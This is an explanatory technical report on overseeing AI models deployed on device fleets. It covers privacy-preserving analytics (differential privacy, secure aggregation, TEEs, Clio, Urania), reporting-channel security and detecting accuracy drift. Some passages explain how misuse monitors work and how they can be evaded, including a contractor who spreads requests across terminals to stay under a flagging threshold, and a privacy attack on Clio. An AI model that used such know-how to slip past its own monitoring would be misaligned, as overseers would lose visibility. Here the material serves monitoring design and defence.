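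Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version of the act that would accept "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. She says she has no legal experience, but she raises the practical objection that operators who know when inspectors are coming can move chips before or after the visit. A chip that has to respond to a landmark server at unpredictable times is harder to hide.

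Even a perfect location check would show an AI developer little about how a chip is being used. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might be running a hospital's assistant, or a customer in a third country might be renting it to train a weapons model. The Commerce Department therefore has separate rules on remote access. The developer could use a location check to test a partner's promise to run its model in Europe, but an error of 20 miles might place a Geneva data centre in France, which is in the European Economic Area, unlike Switzerland. The chip's location also wouldn't show whether someone had copied the logs to another country.

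The method suits data centres much better than repair terminals. If a mobile network added 50 ms to a terminal's reply, the developer would know only that the terminal was within about 5,000 km. An offline terminal couldn't reply.

### Keeping attackers out of the reporting channel

Reporting software can make a device less secure, because it handles sensitive records and usually has an outside connection. If the program on the 50,000 repair terminals also accepted instructions, anyone who broke into the developer's server could reach every terminal.

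Even a cautious design like Fleet Intelligence's carries some of this risk. Its agent, the program on the customer's servers, is read-only, so it collects data but doesn't change how the machine is set up. But NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* tells customers to install and upgrade the agent with root rights, which give full control of the machine. If an attacker slipped a malicious version into an upgrade, the customer's administrator would install it with those rights. An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's *Releases* also lists a change to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker uses specially written input to make a database run commands. The copy doesn't mention anyone exploiting the flaw.

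A developer can limit the damage from a compromised reporting program by giving it very narrow permissions. On a repair terminal, the program needs to read one folder of log entries and send data to one address. It doesn't need to open other files, start programs or control the pump. Updates and remote commands should go through a separate program with its own keys, so that a flaw in the reporting program doesn't let an attacker install a new model.

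Air-gapped sites can add protection by sending reports through a data diode, which prevents both outside attackers and the developer from sending anything back through it. Someone at the refinery would therefore have to type in the verifier's nonce or carry it in on a disk. The log server also can't receive confirmation that a report arrived, so it has to send each one several times and keep the original. Location can't be measured by delay, because that requires a reply to an incoming signal.

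The deployer should also be able to inspect what the software sends. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, and customers can have the agent write sample output to their own machines. Reading the code is most useful if customers can also build the program from it and confirm that the result matches the one Nvidia supplies. Otherwise, the installed program might contain something the published code does not.

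If the terminal encrypts its reports so that only the developer can read them, the customer has to trust the developer's account of what they contain. It would be better for the terminal to sign each entry and leave it readable, and for the customer's gateway to encrypt it after the customer has reviewed it. The customer could then withhold an entry, as the F-35 partners could with their filter, but couldn't alter one without invalidating the signature. Because the terminal numbers everything it sends, the developer would also see how many entries the customer had withheld.

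Customers will also want to know whether the software's purpose might change. When NVIDIA announced its software in December 2025, it described an optional service to help data centres run efficiently, and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Within a year, the company had made the service compulsory for some customers and was promoting it as a way to catch smugglers. The software may still be read-only, but a customer that installed it to find overheating chips could reasonably feel that the agreement had changed. A developer can prevent some of this distrust by specifying in the contract what its reporting software may collect and who may see it, and by asking for the customer's consent before changing either.

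## Learning from many devices without reading individual records

The developer can use several methods to learn how many of the 50,000 terminals have a particular fault without being able to read any terminal's records. The methods differ in how accurate the totals are and whom the technicians have to trust.

Most of these methods use differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be the program that produces the result, and let x and x′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one has an extra record. Then for any group E of possible results,

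Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, sometimes zero. With δ at zero and ε at 1, adding one technician's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection.

### Adding noise on each terminal

With randomised response, each terminal randomises its own answer before sending it. Suppose the developer asks every terminal whether its camera failed a self-test this week. The terminal sends the true answer with probability

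p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 0.731, so a "yes" is 2.7 times as likely from a terminal with a broken camera as from one with a working camera. If someone who intercepted the answer had thought there was a 1 percent chance that this camera was broken, a "yes" would raise that only to 2.7 percent.

The developer can correct for the false answers because it knows how common they are. If y is the observed share of yes answers, the estimated share of broken cameras is

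(y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If 1 percent of the cameras are broken, the developer should expect 27.36 percent of terminals to answer yes, and the formula converts this back to 1 percent. But only about 366 of the 13,678 expected yes answers come from terminals with broken cameras. Chance variation among the rest gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points. The developer could easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, so it can't tell 100 broken cameras from 900.

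In return, the technicians don't have to trust anyone who handles their answers after the data leaves the terminal. They still need to trust the software that randomises the answers, and since it may well come from the developer, somebody independent should check it.

### Hiding each value inside a total

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal a total but none of the numbers in it. Suppose three terminals have counted 3, 5 and 2 failed tool calls. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one terminal adds to its count and the other subtracts.

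| Terminal | Failed calls | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 with B, +4 with C | 14 |
| B | 5 | −7 with A, +6 with C | 4 |
| C | 2 | −4 with A, −6 with B | −8 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The masks cancel, so the developer learns that there were ten failures but not how many each terminal had. Real systems choose masks from a very large range and let the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, which makes each message look completely random.

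The technicians have to trust the cryptography and trust that most of the other participants are genuine. If the developer secretly ran A and B, it could subtract their counts from the total and learn that C had two failures. An exact total can also reveal a person's count if the developer compares it with the total from before that person joined. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some systems therefore have each device add a little noise, so that the total has enough for differential privacy.

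Lost connections are another problem. If C went offline after A and B had sent their numbers, the developer would get 18 instead of 8, because nothing would cancel the masks A and B shared with C. Older protocols repair this with extra rounds of messages, which require the remaining terminals to stay online.

### Adding noise once, to the total

In central differential privacy, the terminals send true answers to one trusted party, which adds them up and publishes the total with random noise. One terminal can change the number of broken cameras by at most one, so at ε = 1 it is enough to add Laplace noise of scale 1. This noise is rarely more than a few units from zero, so a true count of 500 might be published as 499 or 502.

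The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 terminals, or 0.003 percent of the fleet, which is roughly 150 times smaller than the error from randomised response. The developer would need more than a billion terminals to match this accuracy with randomised response. The gap is this large because randomised response adds noise 50,000 times, while the central method adds it once.

However, the party that adds up the answers can read all of them. If the developer does it, the technicians have to trust the developer with the records the method was supposed to protect. This is the main reason for doing the analysis inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where even the machine's operator can't read the records. The technicians then have to trust the chip maker and the published program instead of the developer.

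Google wanted its keyboard app, Gboard, to learn new words that many people type without learning anyone's private words. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the old method, which added noise on each phone at ε = 10 per phone per day, took weeks and often found no new words in languages with few users. With a TEE, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per phone per week. The new method gave much stronger privacy protection and better results, though the new system also reached more phones, which may explain some of the improvement in results.

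Under either method, privacy weakens each time the developer asks about the same records. The values of ε add up, so a terminal that answers a question at ε = 1 every day for a week is protected only at ε = 7. The developer could also average several noisy totals to remove most of the noise. A good system therefore limits how often it uses each record.

### Google's system, from phone to published result

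In October 2025, Google described a system that combines a TEE, a language model and central differential privacy. Cheu and colleagues explain how it works:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE. It first checks that the service's software is listed in a public log, where outsiders can inspect it.
2. The phone encrypts the record and attaches an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the record, sets ε and δ, and limits how many results may include the record.
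3. Google's servers store the encrypted record and pass it along, but they can't read it. The key service gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows and that run in a TEE.
4. Inside the TEE, a language model reads each record separately and answers a question about it, such as what its topic is. The system resets the model each time so that nothing carries over to the next record.
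5. Another program limits how much each record can contribute, counts the answers and adds noise to the totals.
6. The key service notes that the system has used the records, and then lets the analyst see the noisy totals.

Analysts can change the language model's question at any time, because the noise protects people whatever the question is. They can also ask about the quality of AI output. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) suggests having the model in the TEE grade the output of a smaller model on the phone. For the repair assistant, the model in the TEE could compare each recommended torque with the manual and release only the number of mistakes.

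Cheu and colleagues also show why fake records are a threat. The system must limit how many categories one record can count towards, and it chooses the limit by examining a sample of records. If it did this without noise, an attacker could mix Alice's record with 99 fake ones, chosen so that the limit would equal the number of categories in her record. The system therefore also adds noise when choosing the limit.

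The paper describes some remaining weaknesses. The system doesn't yet prevent side-channel attacks, which could exploit even the size of an encrypted record. Its protections also depend on the chip maker not secretly cooperating with Google, and outsiders can't verify that the system deletes records on time.

Google has used the system to learn whether people use Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises speech, for reminders, business meetings or something else. The system takes some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", and Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model, sorts them by topic. The published result is an example chart of how common each topic is, with ε = 1. The chart shows that the method works in a real product, but not whether the app's transcripts or summaries are any good.

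Google's two accounts of the protection differ. Lagzdin and Ramage say that ε = 1 applies to each user. Cheu and colleagues say that the system treats each upload separately, and that a customer who wants protection per user has to schedule uploads carefully. Both could be true if each phone uploaded only once, but someone who uploaded 20 transcripts might have only the protection of ε = 20.

The system is also fairly slow. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* says that Google runs it on ordinary processors rather than AI accelerators and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. The repair fleet would need 100 such batches a day to cover all its requests, but its random sample of 10,000 would fit in one.

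For most fleets, the language model's mistakes will matter much more than the noise. Suppose 500 terminals in a fleet of 50,000 have a fault. If the model identifies all of them but also wrongly reports the fault on 1 percent of the healthy terminals, the total will be about 995, nearly twice the true number. Noise of one or two terminals makes little difference to an error that large, so the developer should first test the model on records with known answers.

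### One message from a terminal that is rarely online

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) announced a new form of secure aggregation in which each device sends only one message. The two earlier generations that Google used both needed several rounds of communication.

In a simplified version, each terminal chooses its own mask. A sends 3 + 20 = 23, B sends 5 + 41 = 46 and C sends 2 + 11 = 13. The total is 82. A small committee of other devices holds pieces of the masks. No member knows any terminal's mask, but together they can work out that the masks total 72, and the developer subtracts this from 82 to get 10. The real protocol uses encryption that lets the server add up values without decrypting them, and it includes noise for differential privacy.

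This suits a terminal that spends most of its time in a valley without reception, because it can send its message during a brief connection and then go offline. If it never connects, the committee leaves out its mask and the total is still correct for the others. The committee members need to be reachable later, so the repair company might choose terminals in workshops with good reception. It should avoid choosing them all from one customer, who could then combine the pieces.

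Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's *OPA* (2024), which predates Google's announcement, also has each device and each committee member send only one message per total. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a different design, points out that OPA needs more computation as the amount of data and the size of the committee grow. This is a serious problem when secure aggregation is used to train models with millions of parameters, but much less of one when a terminal reports twenty counts.

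Google runs the new protocol inside a TEE, and an attacker who broke into the TEE still couldn't read individual values. The server can only add numbers, though. It can't use a large language model to read the transcripts, as the Recorder system does, so each device has to analyse its own records first. Google plans to use the protocol first in SafetyCore, an Android component that helps protect people from unwanted content. SafetyCore would send data on how well the warnings work, while the content stays on the phone.

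### Summarising conversations with a language model

With counts, the developer can find only the problems it thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for finding unexpected ones. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software groups similar summaries into clusters, discards clusters that contain too few people or conversations, and has a language model describe the rest. Finally, a model checks the descriptions for anything private.

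Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Running it costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, analysing the repair fleet's daily sample would cost about five dollars.

But Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) argued that adding enough conversations at the right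 time would be possible but too difficult to be worth the trouble. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London had also spent two weeks trying to identify people in data from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and failed.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who add their own conversations. They found fewer vulnerable conversations when the system analysed more of them, so Anthropic's large volume of traffic probably does reduce the risk. A developer that used the same method on one small customer's records wouldn't have that advantage, and any employee with a terminal could add conversations.

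Google's differentially private alternative is Urania, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It adds noise when it clusters conversations and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A language model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions receives only the most common keywords, so it has no conversation text to leak.

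Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio, using public conversations. The table gives the overlap between the topics the two systems found. Total ε includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | None | None | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
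| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

The loss is severe. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one, and even the "high privacy" setting gives weaker protection than the ε = 1 that Google reports for Recorder. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but rare ones seem most at risk, and for the repair company a new fault would start as a rare topic.

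Language models that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The privacy test was also undemanding. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) report that an attack meant to detect whether a conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. The stronger arguments for Urania are its mathematical guarantee and the information Annamalai and colleagues extracted from Clio.

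More data can make the noise less of a problem. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They found roughly 800 usable clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. They could report, for instance, that nearly 80 percent of the conversations about viral trends involved pictures of people. But the noise was still too great for precise comparisons of how people worded their requests.

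Summaries can also mislead for reasons other than noise. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask its model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when nothing went wrong. The repair company should therefore always allow "no problem" as an answer. Anthropic also found that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). It had outside researchers test their questions on public conversations first, but some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

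### Finding the one misused terminal

None of these methods can identify the contractor who wants to disable a plant's safety interlocks. If the developer asks how many terminals have received questions about disabling interlocks, the answer might be "about six", which is a useful warning if the usual number is zero. But the developer can't find out which six, because differential privacy requires any answer to be almost as likely without a particular terminal's record as with it. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as an advantage, since even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that user. A system that withholds small categories, as Google's can, might not release a count as low as six.

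Clio also isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to accounts. Anthropic used this method to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. The bans were possible only because Anthropic could trace the conversations to accounts. Company policy, rather than a mathematical guarantee, protected other users from the same scrutiny.

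Alternatively, each terminal could check for misuse itself and send the developer an alert identifying the terminal, but most alerts may be about innocent people. Suppose people are misusing five of the 50,000 terminals, and the guard model detects four of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The developer would receive about 54 alerts, about 50 of them false. The terminal could instead warn only its user or the customer's security officer, but the developer wouldn't know whether anyone had acted on the warning.

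The developer could reduce false alarms by requiring several flags before it can read anything. Each time the guard model flags a request, the terminal would send the encrypted request and a piece of the decryption key. The developer could reconstruct the key from ten pieces sent by the same terminal, but would learn nothing from nine. The contractor's forty questions, spread evenly over six terminals, would put at most seven on each, so he would stay below the threshold even if the guard model flagged every one. A threshold of five would catch him, but an engineer whose job is testing interlocks might reach it in a morning. Customers would also need a say in any change to the guard model, because the developer could read more of their records by making it flag more kinds of request.

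The developer can also send its warning about six terminals to the plant's security officer and ask them to investigate, since the plant has the full logs. The developer then doesn't see anyone's records, and no new cryptography is needed. But this takes longer, and it won't work if the plant's own managers hired the contractor to disable the interlocks.

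## Detecting declining accuracy without correct answers to compare with

Developers can measure accuracy by counting mistakes if they know the correct answers, but remote systems rarely supply them. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who use models on their phones don't label their data, so engineers have nothing to compare the predictions with. In other settings, the correct answer comes late. If a hospital's model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, staff may have to wait two weeks to find out whether it was right.

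With the repair assistant, the findings stay in the deployer's maintenance records. Technicians can mark an answer as wrong, but if a bolt works loose in March, hardly anyone will connect it with an answer from January. The developer therefore has to rely on indirect signs.

### Four kinds of change

Several changes can make a model less accurate, and some leave more evidence than others. In the table, "runtime" means the software that runs the model on the device.

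| What changes | Example | What the developer is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (data drift) | Cold weather brings more questions about frozen pipes | A different mix of requests, though the answers may be as good as before |
| How common each correct answer is (label drift) | After a bad batch of bearings, "worn bearing" is the right diagnosis for 30 percent of noisy pumps instead of 10 | More diagnoses of worn bearings, but probably not enough of them |
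| The relation between input and correct answer (concept drift) | A manufacturer raises the tightening torque for a bolt from 40 to 55 newton metres | Nothing, because technicians ask the same question and get the same confident answer |
| A sensor or the runtime | A scratched lens blurs photographs, or an update cuts off long questions | Often a sudden change on terminals that share a camera or software version |

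Terms vary between authors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, which developers often have to watch because they don't have the correct answers. The paper also says that label drift seldom happens alone.

A single statistic can't show which kind of change has occurred. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, describe a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. The model's data suddenly shows far fewer page visits from younger users. The engineers can wait if an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors. They need to retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, or repair the data if a database change has corrupted it. The statistical alert would look the same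 in all three cases, so the engineers have to check the error logs and find out what was happening in the market.

### The main tests

| Test | What it compares | What it needs from the terminal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | The share of requests in each category, now and in a reference period | A category for each request, and a few counts | It misses any change within a category |
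| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | The distribution of one quantity, such as the brightness of photographs, now and in a reference period | The individual values, or detailed counts | It examines one quantity at a time |
| Change in confidence | The probabilities the model gave its answers, now and earlier | Access to those probabilities, and very little computing | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Comparison with a stronger model | Both models' answers to the same requests | A small sample of full requests | The stronger model also makes mistakes |
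| Delayed human labels | The model's answers and what people later found | A record linking each answer to the finding | It is slow and expensive |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how much two distributions differ at the point where they differ most. Suppose 30 percent of last month's photographs and 48 percent of this week's were darker than a certain level, and the gap was smaller at every other level. The test result would be 0.18. If the reference set is large, chance alone would produce a result above roughly 1.63/√n only 1 percent of the time, where n is the number of new photographs. For 200 photographs that limit is about 0.12, so a result of 0.18 is good evidence of a change. It would not be good evidence with only 20 photographs, because the limit is then about 0.36.

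Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With ten million requests a day, the limit would be about 0.0005, so a shift of a twentieth of a percentage point would set off an alarm. For the fleet as a whole, the developer should pay much more attention to the size of a change than to its statistical significance.

Monitoring a model's confidence takes little extra computation because the model already calculates it. Hao and colleagues tested this method on animal photographs, half of which they had altered in one of 16 ways, such as adding blur or snow. Their detector flagged a photograph whenever the model gave its most likely answer a probability below a threshold, set at 0.9 by default. Its best F1 score was 0.73. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of altered photographs that the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because half the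 photographs were altered, flagging every one would have scored 0.67, so individual flags are weak evidence. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did slightly better on batches of more than four photographs. Hao and colleagues still chose the threshold, partly because a phone might take a long time to collect a batch.

A stronger model can judge the answers themselves. The repair company could run a larger model on the random sample its terminals already send and count how often that model thinks an answer is wrong. Experts then need to check only a few hundred of its judgements. Suppose the larger model calls 10 percent of the answers wrong. The experts find that 60 percent of those really are wrong, along with 3 percent of the answers it had approved. The estimated error rate is

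0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.087,

or 8.7 percent. The experts are needed because the two models may share a mistake. If both learned the old torque, they will agree on it.

Human findings are the best evidence, provided the developer chooses the cases at random. Technicians tend to open pumps that seem to be in trouble, so repair records could understate or overstate the assistant's accuracy, depending on how well it handles difficult pumps. If the developer paid for inspections of 300 randomly chosen pumps and the assistant had diagnosed 270 correctly, its estimated accuracy would be 90 percent, give or take about 3.4 points. The inspections might take months, but the developer could use them to check whether its faster tests measured anything useful.

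### A change in the mix of requests

Switch Labs' *Detecting model drift in production*, a company's technical documentation, gives the formula for the population stability index (PSI). If p is a category's share of current requests and q is its share in the reference period, then

PSI = the sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Suppose the repair assistant receives three types of request.

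| Type of request | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault | 70% | 55% | 0.0362 |
| Ordering a part | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Reading a gauge from a photograph | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.117 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.117 is a moderate change. More than half of the 0.117 comes from the smallest category, which has doubled.

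The index shows that technicians are asking for different things, but not whether the assistant has become less accurate. Suppose the assistant diagnoses 90 percent of faults correctly and gets 95 percent of part orders right. If it also reads 96 percent of gauges correctly, the new mix of requests raises its overall accuracy from 91.6 to about 92.5 percent. If it reads only 40 percent correctly, its overall accuracy falls from 86 to about 81 percent. The index is 0.117 in both cases. The index could also stay at zero after the change in torque, while hundreds of technicians received dangerous advice.

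Small samples can also produce a high index by chance. If a terminal calculated the index from only 20 requests, the index would exceed 0.1 about 36 percent of the time even if the underlying mix had not changed. With a full day's 200 requests, this would almost never happen. These figures assume that requests are unrelated. In practice, one faulty pump can prompt ten questions in an hour, so the index will vary more on real terminals.

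### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A developer can estimate a model's accuracy without new correct answers by averaging the model's confidence, if that confidence is well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent, and likewise at other levels.

Suppose that on a normal day a terminal answers 120 requests with 95 percent confidence, 60 with 80 percent and 20 with 50 percent. The developer can expect 114 + 48 + 10 = 172 correct answers, or 86 percent. On a cold day with many unfamiliar questions, the counts might be 80, 80 and 40. The estimate then falls to 160 correct answers, or 80 percent, which warns the developer of a problem and gives a rough idea of its size.

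The estimate is reliable only if a given level of confidence still means the same chance of being right. Suppose 30 of the 120 most confident answers on a normal day concern the bolt whose torque has changed. The assistant is as confident as before, so the estimate stays at 86 percent, but all 30 answers are now wrong and true accuracy is about 72 percent. Unfamiliar inputs can also make the estimate too high if the model is too confident about them.

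For a language assistant, the developer must first work out how confidence relates to accuracy. The probabilities of individual words partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase an answer, so a low probability may only mean that the assistant could have worded the same correct advice differently. Experts could mark 2,000 answers, and the developer could then calculate how often the assistant was right at each level of word probability. The developer would need to repeat this for every new version, including versions compressed for small devices.

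Another test measures how much models disagree with one another. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed one for models that sort inputs into classes in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train the model's last layer to represent many slightly different versions of itself. On familiar data, they repeatedly record the highest rate at which any sampled version disagrees with the main prediction. After deployment, the monitor calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is unusually high. The monitor doesn't need correct answers or the original training data, so it could run on an edge device.

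Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known declines in accuracy, accepting a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected the decline 69 percent of the time for heart-disease records, 74 percent for everyday photographs and 99 percent for images of lymph-node tissue. With batches of 10, the detection rates were 38, 40 and 89 percent. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs. Another method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it needs the training data and has to keep adjusting a model during monitoring.

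The hospital results are perhaps more useful to a developer deciding whether to trust such alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-year periods. The model's accuracy barely changed, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, its accuracy fell and the monitor detected the drop. But the method would probably miss the new torque, because all the sampled versions would have learned the old one from the same data.

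### Five hundred false alarms a day

If every terminal runs one test a day with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the developer gets about 500 alarms a day even when all 50,000 terminals are healthy. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take 83 hours, more than ten engineers could do in an eight-hour day. Over a year, a healthy terminal has a 97 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Even if 50 terminals had a real fault, most of the alarms would be false, as with the misuse alerts.

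The developer can make each test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 1 percent, the developer would need to set each terminal's false-alarm rate at one in five million. This makes real changes much easier to miss. For 200 requests in three categories, the alarm level for the stability index would rise from about 0.046 to about 0.15, so the shift of 0.117 in the earlier example would usually go unnoticed that day.

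A less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the day's results from most to least surprising. It sets the cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the alarms are false. A developer that can tolerate some wasted checks might set this share at 10 percent.

Grouping terminals will often help more, because those with the same fault tend to have something else in common. Suppose the developer divides the fleet into 200 groups of 250 terminals, and the terminals within each group have the same camera and software version. A healthy group would average 2.5 false alarms a day, and across all 200 groups, a healthy group would reach ten in a day only about once every 20 days. The developer can ignore isolated alarms and investigate the groups that reach ten.

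It would still miss a single terminal with a scratched lens. To catch that kind of fault, it could wait for alarms on two consecutive days, which would reduce the 500 false alarms to about five if one day's false alarms were unrelated to the next day's. But the terminal of a technician who services only one unusual pump would differ from the fleet every day, so its false alarms would repeat. Comparing each terminal with its own past would work better.

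How many false alarms to accept depends on the resources needed to respond to them. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes two detectors that balance the benefit of catching real drift against the resources wasted on unnecessary retraining. The detectors are trained on the original labelled data and need no new labels. Their best F1 scores were 0.94 for models that locate wireless devices and 1.00 for models that detect faulty links. The repair company could apply the same principle by accepting far more false alarms about pressure settings than about part numbers.

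### Tests on fleets of devices

Individual alarms are unreliable, so Nazar, the system that Hao and colleagues built for phones, looks for what the alarms have in common. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) later presented it at a computer systems conference, but the figures below come from the 2023 paper. After each prediction, the phone sends a log entry that records whether confidence was low, along with details such as the time, place and weather. It also uploads a sample of its inputs, 1 percent by default.

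The 2023 paper illustrates the analysis with five entries from two phones, one in New York and one in Helsinki. Both entries from snowy weather have low confidence, compared with one of the three from clear weather, so low confidence is three times as likely in snow. New York might also be a cause, because two of its three entries have low confidence. Nazar then recalculates as if snow had caused the low confidence in both snowy entries. That leaves New York with one unexplained low-confidence entry out of three, which isn't enough for Nazar to treat the city as a separate cause.

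Hao and colleagues tested Nazar on two simulated fleets. One used 27,604 images cut from photographs taken by cars in European cities. The other imitated an app for identifying wild animals, with 16 devices in each of seven locations. They added artificial rain, snow and fog according to weather records from early 2020. Nazar identified the weather causes perfectly in seven of eight scenarios and almost perfectly in the eighth, which had only snow. With the car images, adapting the model separately for each cause gave 10.1 to 19.4 percent higher accuracy than adapting one model to everything.

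These results are encouraging, but they make Nazar look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers created the problems using weather and then gave Nazar weather data to diagnose them. Nazar also lost its advantage in a test with the default level of bad weather where some animals were much more common than others. The researchers acknowledge that if one manufacturer's lenses were faulty and the log didn't record each lens's maker, Nazar might identify a phone model or a city as the cause instead. The repair fleet's logs should therefore include camera types and pump models as well as software versions.

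In *DriftGuard*, Han, Wu and Varghese (2026) compared ways to decide when a fleet of devices needs retraining. They simulated 20 devices over 30 time steps. At each step, two or three devices began to receive a different kind of image, such as sketches instead of photographs. Some systems retrained when the fleet's average accuracy fell too low, and others when the accuracy of a single device or group did. The DriftGuard system groups devices whose models respond to their inputs in similar ways, and usually retrains only a small part of the model for the affected group.

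In one test, all the methods averaged 60 percent accuracy, but DriftGuard needed less than a third as much computing as a standard system that relied on the fleet average. Part of that reduction came from retraining less of the model rather than from grouping. In another test, DriftGuard reached 59 percent accuracy, compared with 49 percent for an existing method that gave each group a separate model. A prototype on 20 Raspberry Pi computers reduced retraining time by up to 20 percent.

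DriftGuard measures accuracy directly, so it needs correct answers, which repair terminals lack. Each simulated device also checked its accuracy on only ten images per step. At 60 percent accuracy, a single device's result would typically be off by about 15 points by chance, which is another reason to group devices before acting.

Responding to drift on the device can also take computing time away from the device's main job. *Remembrall* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing systems that keep adapting a model to new scenes, using 50 hours of video from mobile devices. On a small processor suited to drones and dashcams, the systems spent 71 to 84 percent of their computing time on adaptation, and their accuracy was far lower than on a server. Counting request types or recording the model's confidence takes much less computing time, so a small terminal should probably do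 only that and leave heavier analysis to a server.

### When the fleet average looks fine

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that accuracy rarely declines uniformly. Suppose 2 percent of the repair assistant's requests are in Portuguese, and an update lowers its accuracy in Portuguese from 90 to 50 percent. The fleet average falls by only 0.8 points. If the same update improves accuracy in every other language by one point, the average rises slightly, even though Portuguese-speaking technicians get a wrong answer half the time.

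A random sample of the whole fleet won't quickly reveal a fall in accuracy in one language. If a reviewer reads 480 answers a day, only about ten will be in Portuguese. The developer should take a separate sample from each important language and region. With 200 Portuguese answers, the accuracy estimate would be within about seven percentage points of the true figure, which is close enough to notice a fall to 50 percent. Tests that look only for drift can also miss changes that affect a single group. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) reports changes in subgroups that did not show up in the dataset as a whole.

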